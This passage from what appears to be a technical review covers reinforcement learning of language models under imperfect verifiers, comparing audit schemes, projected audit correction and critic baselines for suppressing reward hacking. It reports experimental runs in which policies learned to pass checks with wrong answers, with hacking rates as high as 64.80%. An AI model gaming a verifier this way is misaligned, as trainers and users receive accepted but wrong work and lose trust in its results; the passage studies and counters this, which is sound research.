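The reallocated version provides more direct evidence. It used the same unbiased formula and nearly the same number of audits but was more likely to audit groups with few passes. Its accuracy was 6.8 points higher than with equal probabilities, which recovered most of the loss. However, this was a single run, and Li and colleagues chose the probabilities using 5,250 labels beyond its 1,498 audits. The run shows that allocation matters, but not that a trainer can get the benefit with fewer labels than a full audit, because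 the combined total was higher than the full audit's.

Two other explanations fit less well:

- *Unfinished answers.* Weighted audits left 3.3% to 13.9% of held-out answers cut off at the length limit. When Li and colleagues let the model continue these answers, only 9 of 1,779 became correct.
- *Normalisation.* The targeted runs divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, and the weighted runs did not. But targeted audits without this division did better still, beating weighted audits by 14.0 and 9.4 points in the two runs that allowed the comparison.

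It is unclear how the noise harms training. It may turn into bias before it reaches the policy. The theory concerns the raw gradient, but the trainer clipped large gradients and used an adaptive optimiser, so rare large corrections may have had less effect than they should. The noise may also have caused individual updates to move the policy too far. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that large gradient errors can make policy updates unstable and, in severe cases, cause the policy to collapse.

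Li and colleagues studied one source of noise in detail in the programming environment. When an audit catches only some of several similar hacks in a group, which ones get the penalty depends on chance. In one test, randomly swapping advantages among the hacks in each group typically changed the update's effect on hacking by 2.2 times its average size. Whole-group audits avoid this noise because all the hacks in a group receive the same reward.

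The average update usually predicted whether hacking would stop. From each run's starting point, Li and colleagues calculated the total advantage that a design would leave on hacks. The sign of this total correctly predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 with predictions registered in advance. So the average update largely determined whether the policy kept hacking, while noise and allocation affected how well it learned the task.

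Targeting can also fail when the audit budget is small. With a budget for auditing 10% of passing responses in the programming environment, targeted audits left hacking at 40% and 45% in two runs, because the penalties in the few audited groups couldn't outweigh the rewards for hacks elsewhere. With the same budget, the group-level correction reduced hacking to 0.82% in a single run. Multiplying the targeted corrections by 3.1 also worked, which suggests that the corrections had been too weak in total. Weighting is therefore more necessary when the budget is small, but it is also noisier.

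These experiments used models with three and four billion parameters, only 40 training steps, and at most three runs per design. The strong check was inexpensive and assumed to be reliable. The audit rates were much higher than in the running example. The factor $(1-p)/p$, which multiplies the audit noise, is 2.6 at an audit rate $p$ of 0.28 and 99 at 0.01. If noise caused the loss of accuracy, rarer audits could cause a larger loss, but no run tested this.

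### Keeping the proxy's gradient and correcting it

Moya and colleagues propose a critic-free correction that leaves the verifier's rewards unchanged and adds a separate term to the update. Let $P_G$ be the probability of a correct response and $P_H$ the probability of an accepted but wrong one. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so the acceptance probability is $P_G + P_H$. Ordinary training follows the gradient $g$ of this probability.

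Audits provide an estimate of the direction that lowers $P_H$. Following this direction alone could also lower $P_G$, since the same parameters produce both kinds of response. *Projected audit correction* therefore removes its component along $g$. A small step in the remaining direction doesn't change the acceptance probability, so $P_G$ rises by as much as $P_H$ falls. The method works if this correction is stronger than the pressure towards errors from the verifier's rewards.

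They also prove that some such information is necessary. Without audits, the same training record could come from a task in which the correct and wrong accepted responses are swapped. An update that reduces errors in one task reduces correct responses in the other, and the record doesn't show which task produced it.

Moya and colleagues used this method in their digit-replacement experiment. Averaged over five runs, correctness was 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of accepted responses and 2.2% under GRPO alone.

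The task made partial audits more likely to work. The hint in every prompt made one particular error easy, so a few audited examples could teach the model to avoid it in general. Correct answers had also made up 30% of the model's training examples before reinforcement learning began.

Li and colleagues tested an adapted version on a larger model in Countdown-Code, with audits of 28% of passing responses. The original version had made the policy collapse within one step. With the adapted version, late hacking rose to 64.80%, compared with 15.20% without the projection. They note that the verifier's rewards still reinforce hacks at every step under this method. The guarantees don't cover the adaptation, so this single run doesn't refute the theory, but it does show that the 95.2% may not carry over to other tasks.

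### One advantage for the whole response

RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage. If a solution has nine good steps and one fatal mistake, they lower the probability of all ten steps. The policy can still learn which step was wrong, because good steps also appear in successful solutions, so the increases and decreases in their probability average out. But this takes many responses, and every token that made no difference to the outcome adds noise to the updates.

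The running example shows how much noise an exact critic could remove. With an exact baseline for the prompt, the multiplier has a second moment of 49.75 at every token, which adds up to 49,750 for a response of 1,000 tokens. With an exact critic and $\lambda = 0$, each token's multiplier is only its own one-step residual. These residuals are uncorrelated and add up to the return minus the prompt's value, so their second moments sum to 49.75. Nearly all of that sum comes from the last token, where the audit reward arrives, and the other 999 tokens contribute at most 0.25 in total.

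Token-level credit could offer at most this thousandfold reduction, and real critics fall far short of it because ordinary ones predict the direction of a value change correctly only about half of the time. Their errors also bias the gradient at $\lambda = 0$, and a bias that repeats in every batch doesn't average out as noise does. A critic-free method can't have this bias. It can learn very slowly when audits are rare, but more audits bring its average update closer to the correct one unless the proxy or the optimiser introduces a bias.

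A method with a critic also avoids this bias if the trainer sets $\lambda = 1$, as Venkatraman and colleagues did throughout. But most of the thousandfold reduction then disappears, because each token's multiplier again contains the full return. The team trained a four-billion-parameter model in four settings. An ordinary critic did better than a group average in some and slightly worse in another, while critics with extra information, such as a reference solution, did best in all four.

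A critic can legitimately use such information if it doesn't depend on the token being scored. Other responses to the same prompt and their rewards both qualify. When audits are rare, most of those rewards are missing, but a reference solution remains just as informative, and an expert can write it once for a prompt that the policy will attempt many times.

Venkatraman and colleagues also combine the two kinds of baseline. Their method, TETHER, uses

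$$b = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{group}} + \rho\,V_\phi(s_t),$$

where $b_{\text{group}}$ is the leave-one-out average and $\rho$ is the number that best predicts the observed returns. If the critic is poor, $\rho$ falls towards 0 and the method behaves like RLOO. With weighted rewards, this safeguard would be unreliable, since the returns are so noisy that good and bad baselines predict them almost equally badly. A trainer could instead choose $\rho$ using plain rewards from held-out audits, and replace the group average with a running average of recent audits.
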